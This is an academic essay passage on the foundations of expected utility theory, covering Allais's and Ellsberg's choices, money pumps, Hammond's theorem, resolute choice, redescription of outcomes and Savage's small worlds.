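Under tree consequentialism, an agent at any point in a decision tree chooses by considering only what can still happen from there. This sounds like common sense, since nobody can do anything about a prize they have already failed to win. If every derivation of EU theory relied on this principle, their agreement would add much less support for the theory, and any reason to reject the principle would count against all of them. The best-known reason for rejecting it comes from two choices that Allais devised.

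### Allais's choices as a single tree

Allais's first question offers a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. His second offers a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. *Expected Utility Theory* (Mongin 1997) gives the original prizes as 100 and 500 million francs. Most people took the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance in the second, and Allais argued that they could have good reasons for both.

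As in the simpler version of Allais's example, no utilities fit both answers. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer implies that $0.11\,u(\$1\text{M})$ exceeds $0.10\,u(\$5\text{M})$, and the second implies the reverse.

We can redraw both questions as one decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. It starts with a draw. There is an 89% chance that the agent receives a fixed prize $Z$, and that is the end of the matter. Otherwise, the agent chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, the two possible plans have these results:

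| Plan | If $Z$ is $1 million | If $Z$ is nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million | $1 million for certain | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Take the gamble | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million |

The first column of results corresponds to Allais's first question and the second to his second. They differ only in $Z$. Before the draw, an agent with the common preferences plans to take the million if $Z$ is $1 million and to gamble if $Z$ is nothing. But an agent who reaches the choice knows that the draw did not produce $Z$, and faces the same two options whatever $Z$ was. If only these options matter, an agent who prefers one of them must choose it in both cases, and so abandon one of its plans.

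Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls gives a tree of the same kind. A yellow ball pays a prize set in advance. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets $100 on red or on black. People typically plan to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays $100, although they would face the same choice in either case after hearing "not yellow".

It is tempting to defend Allais's pattern by treating $Z$ as a safety net. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that someone with a large sum to fall back on can afford more risk elsewhere. One commenter on the essay noticed that this gets the pattern backwards, because people play safe when $Z$ is $1 million and gamble when it is nothing. The appeal of certainty explains the answers better, since a certain million is available only when $Z$ is $1 million too. (Others count disappointment at losing a sure million as part of the outcome,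 which removes the conflict with EU theory but requires a view about what outcomes may include.)

### How a trader exploits the abandoned plan

Suppose the agent would take the $1 million if it reached the choice. It holds a ticket for the tree in which $Z$ is nothing. If the draw succeeds, the ticket becomes the gamble on $5 million, so before the draw it amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million. A trader announces in advance that he will give the agent $1 million for the gamble if the draw succeeds. He also says he will withdraw this offer if the agent pays him $100 now.

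The agent knows that it would accept the later offer, so keeping the ticket without paying amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million. The agent prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, even at a cost of $100, so it pays. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept that chance for free and been $100 richer however the draw turned out. An agent who would take the gamble at the choice has the same problem when $Z$ is $1 million. It starts with a certain $1 million, foresees that it would swap the money for the gamble, and pays to prevent the swap.

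Those pumps, which follow a design in *Money-Pump Arguments*, depend on what the agent would do at the later choice. The book also describes a pump that uses only the two answers Allais recorded. If a fair coin lands heads, the agent holds the 11% chance of $1 million, and if it lands tails, the agent holds the gamble from the first question. After the toss, the trader offers to swap that holding for the option the agent prefers, for a fee of $100. The agent pays in both cases, on heads to get the 10% chance of $5 million and on tails to get the certain million.

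| Policy | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the swap on heads and on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | none |
| Accept the swap on heads and on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% | $100 |

Viewed from before the toss, the swaps cost $100 and leave the agent's chances unchanged. An agent who foresees the swaps will therefore pay $50 before the toss to get rid of the trader. This requires only a preference for paying $50 rather than $100 for the same chances, not a controversial attitude to risk. The $50 is still wasted, because the agent could have refused the swaps.

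The coin trick also works on Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent holds a bet on black if the coin lands heads and a bet on "red or yellow" if tails. The agent will pay to exchange the first for a bet on red and the second for a bet on "black or yellow". With or without the exchanges, it has an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that such a scheme exists, under very general conditions, for any agent that cares whether it knows the probabilities.

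In each case the agent loses because of what it does at the later point in the tree. On heads, it evaluates the swap while ignoring what it would have done on tails. If it considered the whole tree, it would see that the swaps achieve nothing.

### Hammond's theorem

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the economist Peter Hammond (1988) derived the independence axiom using decision trees, but no trader or loss. Later writers usually say he proved that tree consequentialism and *dynamic consistency* together imply the axiom. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start.

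Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument as it applies to a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice in every finite tree. The proof uses different labels, which are easy to confuse. By "consistency" he means tree consequentialism, which requires the rule to recommend the same thing at a given point as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. By "consequentialism" he means that if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both, whatever their shape. One tree may offer every plan as a single irrevocable choice at the start, while the other lets the agent choose as it goes along. An agent that chooses as it goes along must therefore end up with what it would have picked at the start, which gives dynamic consistency.

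Independence follows in two steps. Suppose the agent picks lottery $L$ over lottery $M$ in a straight choice.

1. Give the agent a chance $\lambda$ of facing that choice, and otherwise lottery $N$. On reaching the choice, the agent picks $L$, because only the options still open matter. Its behaviour in this tree therefore leads to $\lambda L + (1-\lambda)N$.
2. Now offer a straight choice between $\lambda L + (1-\lambda)N$ and $\lambda M + (1-\lambda)N$. The same two lotteries are available as in the tree, so the agent must again end up with $\lambda L + (1-\lambda)N$.

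The same method rules out cycles. Suppose the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A when it faces them in pairs. Offered all three, it must find at least one acceptable, say A. Now suppose it can either take B or go on to a choice between A and C. The same three options are available, so A must still be an acceptable result. But if the agent reaches the second choice, it picks C. The same contradiction follows if the acceptable option is B or C instead.

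Hammond's premises yield only a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. For example, an agent might always prefer the larger chance of the best outcome, however small the difference, and look at the chance of the second-best outcome only to break ties. This agent satisfies all three premises without maximising expected utility, so deriving expected utility requires a separate continuity assumption.

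He calls his consistency condition "almost tautological" because an agent who has reached some point in a decision tree faces only the rest of the tree, so a different recommendation made earlier has no force. He allows that a past resolution might matter ethically, but then he wants the description of the outcomes to include whether the agent kept it. He also complains that most critics of expected utility theory have not really understood it. He names Machina and McClennen as exceptions, though both rejected his consistency condition.

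### Keeping the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen set out conditions on choice over time that imply the usual axioms, and argued that these conditions can conflict. According to the thesis *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he questioned two premises of exploitation arguments. The first, plan reduction, is roughly that a plan is exactly as good as the lottery it produces. The second, separability, is another name for tree consequentialism.

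McClennen's alternative is *resolute choice*. The agent compares whole plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without a plan. A resolute ticket-holder adopts the plan to gamble, refuses to pay the trader $100, and refuses the $1 million after a successful draw. It therefore keeps its 10% chance of $5 million.

*Sophisticated choice* keeps tree consequentialism instead. The agent works backwards from the last choice, predicts what it will want there, and considers only the plans it will carry out. The ticket-holder who paid the trader was sophisticated in this sense, and paid because it correctly predicted its own future behaviour.

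Mark Machina proposed in 1989 that an agent like this has no conflict to overcome. In his view, a risk the agent has borne remains relevant even after it has come to nothing. An agent who reaches the choice in Allais's tree should therefore evaluate the million and the gamble together with the 89% chance of $Z$ that it faced on the way there. It then prefers the million if $Z$ was $1 million and the gamble if $Z$ was nothing, just as it planned. A resolute agent sticks to its plan despite its present preferences, whereas the present preferences of Machina's agent agree with the plan.

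People do let the past affect their choices in this way. Someone who has eaten fish may reasonably want a different dessert from someone who has eaten curry. But the diner ate the main course, whereas the agent in Allais's tree never received $Z$. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* examines examples in which unrealised branches do seem to matter, and attributes this to confounding factors. For instance, the agent may have made a commitment to someone, or the tree may omit a choice that the agent still has to make. Such factors are not evidence about attitudes to risk. If all the persuasive examples are of this kind, Machina's proposal loses most of its appeal.

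Hill (2020) disputes that agents who depart from EU theory have to make this choice, arguing that the standard treatments formalize dynamic consistency incorrectly and that a better formalization removes its conflict with non-expected utility.

### Objections to resolute choice

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects all of them as replies to money pumps. The most direct is to follow the plan against one's own preference. The ticket-holder prefers the million to the gamble, all things considered, but turns down the million. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational. A defender can answer that having the plan was better than having no plan. Gustafsson replies that this is the wrong comparison after the draw, because the alternative to following the plan is now $1 million, which the agent prefers.

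Adopting the plan might instead change the agent's preferences or make it unable to depart from the plan. In the first case, Gustafsson replies that an agent who must acquire new preferences to escape exploitation has not defended the old ones. In the second, he replies that people who have made a plan can usually still break it. Either way, changing or binding oneself is an option that was not in the original tree, and the trader can use a tree in which this option costs more than his fee. These replies seem right. An agent that can bind itself cheaply and reliably has escaped one trader, but this does not defend its preferences.

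A more promising suggestion is that the agent cares about keeping its plans, or about not being the kind of agent that loses money to traders. Some philosophers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson instead includes everything the agent cares about in a single ranking. The ticket-holder would then compare "the gamble, having kept my plan" with "$1 million, having broken it", and could prefer the first. But Gustafsson asks why anyone should care, after the draw, about a plan that no longer serves its purpose. Similarly, an agent who turns down a good trade only because it could earlier have avoided having to pay for it is worrying about a sunk cost.

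On his remaining version, an agent keeps to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help the ticket-holder, who prefers the million, but it matters for agents who cannot compare their options.

Machina's agent is harder to dismiss. It prefers the gamble at the time of choosing, so it doesn't act against its preference, and it need not care about plans. A defender of EU theory can exclude it only by holding that rational agents do not care about what could have happened but didn't. Gustafsson accepts restrictions of this kind on what one may rationally prefer, and admits that they depart from a purely formal approach to decision theory. The threat of losing $100 counts against agents who foresee that they will abandon their plans, but the argument against an agent who will carry out its plan relies on a direct judgment about what it is reasonable to care about. A person with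 Allais's preferences may not share that judgment.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) raises a difficulty about the loss on which the argument from exploitation relies. An agent may care about the pattern of a risk for its own sake, or only about the outcomes the risk could lead to. In the first case, the agent's ends are different after the draw, when it faces a different risk, so it is hard to show that its choices serve those ends badly. In the second, the agent can avoid the losing choices without adopting preferences that satisfy EU theory. The argument therefore fails in both cases. The first case remains somewhat uncomfortable, because the ticket-holder could have been $100 richer however the draw turned out. But if it could not make itself carry out the free plan, one can blame that inability rather than its preferences.

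Resolute choice also raises a problem for critics of EU theory. The professor with three contracts could also escape the dean by resolving to keep contract A and refusing every offer. Anyone who uses resoluteness to excuse Allais's preferences must explain why it does not excuse cyclic preferences too. One possible answer is that a resolute agent needs a best plan. Allais's preferences rank every plan in the tree, but cyclic preferences may leave no best plan, because each of the three contracts is worse than one of the others.

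### Whether independence is necessary to avoid exploitation

*On The Independence Axiom* uses the structure of Hammond's theorem to argue against EU theory. Independence follows from dynamic consistency and tree consequentialism together, but according to the essay, dynamic consistency alone is enough to prevent exploitation. An agent that keeps to its plans can therefore drop tree consequentialism, violate independence and still lose nothing to the trader. This is possible, but one commenter who accepted it still thought the essay had given no good reason to drop tree consequentialism. Someone who drops it chooses an option that satisfies their preferences less well than another available one, which is also what seems wrong with paying a trader for nothing. Machina would reply that these preferences already take account of the earlier risk.

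The essay also claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Another commenter pointed out that this is false on the usual definition of a money pump. The author conceded this and narrowed the claim to say that sophisticated choosers avoid losing through a series of trades accepted one by one, but may still settle for dominated plans. Avoiding that kind of loss does little to help the ticket-holder, who wastes $100 by accepting a single trade.

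The essay offers ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, as evidence that resolute agents are more than a theoretical possibility. An agent in this theory maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. It behaves like someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth when its investments multiply its wealth, and expected money when gains and losses simply add up. The essay treats this switch as a violation of independence, and says the agent is safe because it evaluates its whole future at once and never departs from its plan.

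Commenters objected that agents who obey independence also keep to their plans. To make its case, the essay would need a decision tree in which the growth-maximising plan differs from what the agent would choose on reaching some later point, and it does not supply one. Another objection was that an agent who always maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth satisfies independence by construction, yet makes the same choices as a growth-maximiser about investments that multiply. The author answered that the two agents differ when gains add rather than multiply, because the logarithm still makes the first agent cautious. The objector replied that the logarithm is almost a straight line for bets that are small relative to wealth, so the difference nearly vanishes. For large bets, the caution protects growth from ruin. Resolute choice may still be a safe way to violate independence,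 but ergodicity economics is a doubtful example of it.

### Which derivations use the premise

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested in 2022 that every axiomatic derivation of utility he knew of assumes that an agent should ignore what can no longer happen. For example, once a coin has landed heads, the agent should stop caring about what would have happened on tails. The five main derivations of EU theory do not all make this assumption in the same form.

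| Derivation | Uses tree consequentialism? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Money pumps | yes | the premise itself |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | no | the independence axiom |
| Savage | no | the sure-thing principle |
| Dutch book | no | the package principle |
| Wald | no | expected utility for the chances within each state |

Money-pump arguments depend on tree consequentialism for much more than independence. Gustafsson also lists it among the assumptions of his arguments against cycles, for completeness and for transitivity. Of his main arguments, only the one for continuity does not list it directly, and that one takes the other three axioms as already established. A reader who rejects tree consequentialism therefore cannot rely on any of these arguments, or on Hammond's theorem, which has it as an axiom.

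Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves a sequence of choices. Hammond points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended reducing a multistage problem to a single choice of strategy, and that Savage defined an act as an assignment of consequences to states. Because these frameworks leave out the order of events, tree consequentialism cannot be stated in them. They assume independence or the sure-thing principle directly. According to Mongin, critics have attacked these two axioms in broadly similar ways, which has led to parallel alternatives. He adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern left the independence axiom implicit and that others made it explicit in the early 1950s.

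One can hold either view without the other. A sophisticated chooser with Allais's preferences accepts tree consequentialism but violates independence, and someone could accept independence as a rule for comparing lotteries while having no opinion about what to do halfway through a tree. But the usual informal argument for the sure-thing principle places the agent at the later point in the tree, considering only what can still happen. On this argument, $Z$ should not affect the choice between the million and the gamble, because the choice makes no difference if the draw produces $Z$, and $Z$ is no longer possible if it doesn't. A reader convinced by this accepts the sure-thing principle for the same reason that underlies money pumps, although the formal premises are different.

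Wald's theorem is the clearest exception. His statistician compares whole rules for acting on data before any data arrive, and rejects those that are dominated. The theorem does not require the statistician to ignore observations that did not occur. The best rule for a given prior can nevertheless be found by considering each possible observation separately, because the average risk is a sum with one part for each possible observation, and what the rule prescribes for an observation affects only that part. So an agent who follows Wald can act as tree consequentialism requires without having assumed it.

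The sum splits up in this way because Wald values chances by their expected utility, and for Allais's choices this matters more than the exception does. All the probabilities in those choices are known, so there is only one state, and the undominated policies are those with the highest expected utility, which is how the theorem valued policies to begin with. A person who gives Allais's answers will not accept that starting point, so the theorem gives them no new reason to change their mind. The Dutch book argument doesn't help either, because Allais supplies the probabilities in both questions.

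Tree consequentialism in the strict sense is therefore a premise of only one of the five derivations, so rejecting it leaves the formal arguments of the other four intact. But every derivation that rules out Allais's pattern contains some form of a broader assumption, that the value of what happens in one branch does not depend on what would have happened in another. Money pumps can therefore add separate support for ruling out that pattern only for a reader who finds it more obvious that unrealised chances are irrelevant after the draw than that they should be ignored beforehand.

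## Whether outcomes and states can be fixed in advance

Someone who gives the popular answers to Allais's questions can also deny having broken any axiom. Winning nothing is bitter after turning down a sure million, but not after taking a long shot. If these are different outcomes, the answers no longer conflict with the independence axiom, and EU theory permits them.

This reply depends on a premise that all five derivations share. Before any of their axioms can apply, someone has to list what can happen and decide which possibilities count as the same.

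### The lists behind the theorems

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a set of prizes, and each prize has to be the same in every lottery that offers it. Their independence axiom relates a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of them, which only makes sense if mixing leaves the prizes unchanged. Mongin points out that the standard framework also treats a lottery over other lotteries as equal to a single lottery with the same final chances. A person who enjoys suspense will not consider the two equal unless the list of prizes includes the suspense.

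Savage's derivation also requires a list of states, and each outcome must be worth the same in every state. In the Dutch book argument, the football supporter ends up 10 cents poorer whatever happens, but this is a loss only if money is all the supporter gets from the bets. Someone who enjoys having money on the team may think 10 cents a fair price. Wald's theorem starts from a table with an entry for each policy in each possible situation. With only the two farms in Carlsmith's example, doing nothing is dominated, but it becomes undominated if the table includes a third farm where the soil is toxic and anyone who plants it falls ill.

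Money pumps depend on the agent ending up with the same thing it had at the start. In an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent with cyclic preferences pays for three swaps of fruit and ends up with an apple again. But a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home also ends up in the same place with less money. Nobody thinks the airline has exploited the tourist, who wanted to visit Paris and come back.

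### Two kinds of nothing

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) examines attempts to protect expected utility theory by describing outcomes more finely. Allais's questions can be represented using a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question: sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
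| First question: gamble | $5 million | nothing, with regret | $1 million |
| Second question: chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second question: chance of $5 million | $5 million | nothing, without regret | nothing |

Under the sure-thing principle, the agent should ignore balls 12 to 100, because the two options in each question pay the same on those balls. If we delete the words about regret, what remains of the two questions is identical, so the answers should match. If we keep those words, the questions differ on ball 11, and the principle no longer requires the answers to match.

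Baccelli and Mongin object that this relabelling stops too early. Someone who takes the sure million and then sees ball 7 has missed $5 million, and may well regret that too. Suppose we count regret everywhere and the agent follows a standard rule, minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In both questions, the largest regret from choosing the million is the difference in utility between $5 million and $1 million, and the largest regret from gambling is the difference between $1 million and nothing. The agent therefore gives matching answers, and Allais's pattern disappears. (A theory of regret by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden can produce the pattern, but only by assuming that each option has its own separate draw.)

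Disappointment explains the answers better. A disappointed agent compares its winnings with the average winnings of the option it chose. That average is $1.39 million for the first gamble and $0.5 million for the second, so winning nothing falls much further below the average in the first gamble. A cautious agent that dislikes falling short can therefore give Allais's answers. But it values a result partly by what the same option would have paid on another ball, which the sure-thing principle forbids. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can both explain the answers and preserve the principle. This is right as long as outcomes are sums of money. A defender could include the size of the disappointment in every outcome. The options in each question would then no longer share a result on balls 12 to 100, so the principle would not apply to them and the answers could not violate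 it.

They are more favourable to redescriptions of Ellsberg's urn, which change the states as well as the outcomes. In these redescriptions, a state specifies both the colour of the ball and the number of black balls in the urn, and an outcome can include the chance of winning that the urn gave the agent. This fits a developed theory of attitudes to unknown chances. However, that theory generalises Savage's, so defending Savage's theory in this way requires revising it.

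### If every difference counts

The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that after such redescriptions "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky argued more generally in 1975 that if outcomes can be interpreted without limits, expected utility theory is compatible with any choices, which makes it empty as both a norm and a description.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has used the same observation to argue that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature maximises expected utility if it assigns utility 1 to making exactly the movements it makes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else.

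The same trick works on the cycle of puppies, flowers and mud, which no utilities can represent when those are the only three outcomes. If "puppies when the alternative was flowers" counts as a different outcome from "puppies when the alternative was mud", and flowers and mud are divided in the same way, there are six outcomes. If the three that the agent chooses have utility 1 and the three that it rejects have utility 0, its choices maximise utility. The theorems are still true, but with the outcomes described this way, they don't rule out any of the agent's choices.

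Refusing all redescription also fails, because it makes sensible choices count as inconsistent. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes the middle of three slices of cake, but takes the smallest when the largest is not on offer. The guest is following a sensible rule of never taking the largest slice available, but the choices are inconsistent if the slices are described only by size, since the middle slice was available both times. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea, but declines once the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person has learned something about the host from the second offer, so having tea there is no longer the same outcome. Anyone who wants to use the axioms to criticise people has to allow some distinctions between outcomes and forbid others.

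### Which differences should count

The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as distinct exactly when the difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other. Under this rule, Sen's guest may distinguish taking a middle slice from taking the largest, because it is reasonable to care about politeness. The agent with the puppies probably may not distinguish outcomes by whether the alternative was mud, since it is hard to see why that should matter.

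The rule sounds right, but we can't use any of the theorems to apply it. Two people may accept every one of Savage's postulates and still disagree about whether regret is a reason to prefer winning nothing in one gamble to winning nothing in another. If it is, Allais's answers may be rational, and if it isn't, they violate the sure-thing principle. So in the hardest case for EU theory, the verdict depends on a judgment about regret that we have to make before using the axioms. Every derivation needs this judgment, so their agreement cannot support it.

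Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" in Broome's rule ambiguous. It may mean only that the preference would make the agent's choices consistent, in which case almost any difference would count. Or it may mean that the preference is justified in itself, in which case we have to ask when politeness is appropriate, and perhaps whether politeness is a good institution. Most decision theory avoids such questions. Baccelli and Mongin also report an objection from the philosopher James Dreier, that someone's choices might be consistent if they had some unusual preference, but if they don't have it, their choices really are inconsistent.

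Dreier's point suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best available rule, but hard to apply. One can ask a guest about cake, but it is much less clear what to ask someone who has just answered Allais's questions. The theorist devised the numbered balls and the label on ball 11, and the person may not recognise them.

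Grace answers Shah in a similar way. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It pays $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts $1 off for limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. An observer can always say that the program wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it was trying to get its user a good membership cheaply, and weighted these aims differently at each step, it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change. According to Grace, coherence arguments restrict combinations of behaviour with real preferences and beliefs, though not behaviour alone. This is a good reply to the charge that coherence arguments are empty, but it assumes there are facts about what an agent prefers apart from what it does, and Grace grants that it is not obvious what those facts are.

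Gustafsson's money-pump arguments depend on a rule for when two outcomes are the same. The professor who pays the dean $20 to keep contract A could object that the outcome is "contract A for $20, when I could have kept it for nothing", which might be worse than contract B even if contract A for $20 is better than B. *Money-Pump Arguments* blocks this objection with a rule close to Broome's: two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Gustafsson then argues that a rational agent does not care, for its own sake, about having missed a free option.

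The rule also deals with a more awkward case. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than be a coward by staying at home. These preferences don't form a cycle, because staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Suppose this person also prefers mountaineering to "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". That completes a cycle, but no trader can exploit it, because offering the mountaineering trip would mean that Rome was no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson's solution is that one may rationally care about the cowardice, but not about the list of alternatives. The outcome is then "staying at home without being a coward", which a trader could, at least in principle, offer against mountaineering, so the money pump works again. Each step is plausible, but the argument depends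 on the rule about what one may rationally care about as much as on the trader.

### Letting the agent go first

Yudkowsky leaves the list of outcomes to the agent. In his introduction to coherence, he says that nothing proves all apples must have the same utility, and that an agent may prefer particular apples. His examples state or imply what someone wants, such as a hospital administrator who cares only about the number of lives saved, and then show that some choices waste it. He allows that a person may value the comfortable feeling of certainty that makes a guaranteed million dollars attractive. But he objects that this person must value the feeling more than what is at stake, which may be reasonable when buying a stuffed toy but not when millions of dollars or human lives depend on the choice.

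We can put a number on that complaint. Let winning nothing without regret have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of 0.8. The popular answer to the second question fits, since 0.10 × 1 is more than 0.11 × 0.8. If $r$ is the utility of winning nothing after turning down a sure million, the popular answer to the first question requires

$$0.8 > 0.10 \times 1 + 0.89 \times 0.8 + 0.01\,r,$$

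so $r$ must be below −1.2. The regret has to take away more than winning $5 million would add. If $1 million has a utility of 0.9 instead, $r$ only needs to be below −0.1, which is easier to believe. So a redescription has consequences, and an agent that offers one in good faith may not like them.

It is hard to hold the agent to these consequences, however. If $r$ is below −1.2, the agent should prefer getting nothing, without regret, to a lottery with a 54% chance of $5 million and a 46% chance of nothing with regret. Most people would find it absurd to have that preference, but nobody can offer them the choice. A lottery can contain "nothing, after turning down a sure million" only for someone who had a sure million to turn down, and that person was not choosing between the lottery and nothing. The more a description includes about how an outcome came about, the fewer lotteries can contain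 that outcome, yet von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences among all lotteries over the listed outcomes.

### Outcomes in states where they cannot occur

The same difficulty is easier to see in Savage's framework. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
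|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The table contains six different outcomes. Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to the two states as an act, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 acts, but the cook can perform only three of them. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. An act like this, with the same outcome in every state, is called a *constant act*. Savage's proof needs one for each outcome, because he defines a preference between outcomes as a preference between the matching constant acts. Abdellaoui and Wakker, whose proof does not need P6, use the same definition.

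Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, call the ability to move outcomes between states "miraculous" in many cases. Savage's cook can perhaps imagine a good six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg, but has to take it seriously enough to rank it against real breakfasts. In another of Savage's examples, a person who bought a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit sits on a beach while friends swim. A constant act would give this person the refreshing swim anyway.

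Their later paper, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, shows that the derivation needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, such as receiving $100 in every state and receiving nothing in every state. The theorem then assigns a utility to every outcome that some act could really produce, and ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. It does not cover acts with infinitely many outcomes. Gaifman and Liu accept this limit, since people choose among finitely many options, and it is hard to see what a practical norm would lose. Impossible acts are therefore a defect of Savage's proof more than of his conclusion. The new proof still assumes that at least two outcomes keep their value from state to state.

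The assumption that any outcome can occur in any state is hard to reconcile with careful description. The walker's table gave "dry, encumbered" a utility of 5 in both rain and sunshine. If carrying an umbrella in sunshine makes the walker feel foolish, that entry covers two outcomes of different value. Splitting it corrects the utilities, but each outcome can then occur in only one kind of weather. The theorems need outcomes described broadly enough to occur in different states and narrowly enough to have accurate utilities.

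### Small worlds

Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. He considered the objection that a person may not know what an act would lead to even in a given state. For example, a cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. Savage answered by adding states. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either does or does not spoil an omelette, which makes four states. He thought it obvious that this works in general.

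One can construct states mechanically by letting each state specify an outcome for every act. A cook with three acts and six outcomes then has 6³ = 216 states. According to *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, even this collection is a "small world" in Savage's sense, because it includes only the acts and outcomes that the agent thought relevant.

Savage explained small worlds with two proverbs. "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would require a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every possible state of the world, and to choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said nobody can even plan a picnic or play chess that way. People also follow the proverb about crossing bridges when they come to them. They confine their attention to a small world, a problem small enough that they can look before they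 leap. Savage could give no precise criteria for choosing the small world, and believed the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

He thought that using a larger world does no harm in principle. If the cook cares about one brown egg in a box of twelve, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state in a small world, but corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states in a larger world that describes the whole box. Expected utility can be calculated in either world with the same result, because the probabilities of the 2,048 states add up to the probability that the brown egg is rotten. This works because the small world merges possibilities without omitting any.

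### Possibilities missing from the list

Adding states helps only with possibilities the agent has thought of. Suppose the sixth egg turns out to be hard-boiled, which the cook had never considered, even as an unlikely possibility. Economists and philosophers call this *unawareness*.

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent gives the new possibility some probability and reduces the old ones in proportion. If the cook's probabilities were 0.9 for a good egg and 0.1 for a rotten one, and "hard-boiled" now gets 0.2, the others become 0.72 and 0.08, so good is still nine times as likely as rotten. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism, because in ordinary learning the agent removes possibilities and scales up the rest. The rule preserves old judgments where the discovery has no bearing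 on them. It does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and it works poorly when the discovery is also evidence about the old ones. If somebody has been putting boiled eggs back in the box, the box may have been out of the fridge, and the cook should perhaps worry more about rot.

A rule for responding to discoveries doesn't help an agent that has to choose before making them. An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add an entry for "something I haven't thought of". But EU theory requires a utility for that entry under each act, and it is hard to have a preference about an outcome without any description of it.

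This hardly matters for the cook, since whatever the entry leaves out is unlikely to be more important than breakfast, but it matters more for people with very broad aims. A 2025 series on the EA Forum, a website about effective altruism, is about unawareness among impartial altruists, who give equal weight to everyone affected, however distant. Carlsmith's gamble, a 1% chance of saving a thousand people, saves ten lives in expectation. Someone who also counts all later effects must ask what those people, their descendants and everyone they influence will do. The ten lives may then be a small part of the total, and most of the rest is missing from any list a person could write.

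The unlisted effects would cancel out if the agent had equal reason to expect good and bad surprises from each option, but this is itself a judgment about possibilities that nobody has described. An altruist who feels unable to make that judgment has no expected utilities to compare, and having five derivations that support comparing them doesn't help.

### Whether rival theories can do without the list

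The need to list outcomes and states in advance would favour a rival to EU theory only if the rival depended less on the list. The cautious rule of considering only the worst case depends on it more. The cautious walker takes an umbrella because getting wet is worse than carrying it. If we add a state in which lightning strikes anyone holding an umbrella, the worst case of taking it becomes death, so the walker leaves it at home, however unlikely the lightning is. A walker who followed EU theory would give the new state a tiny probability and, unless death is enormously bad on the walker's scale, choose as before.

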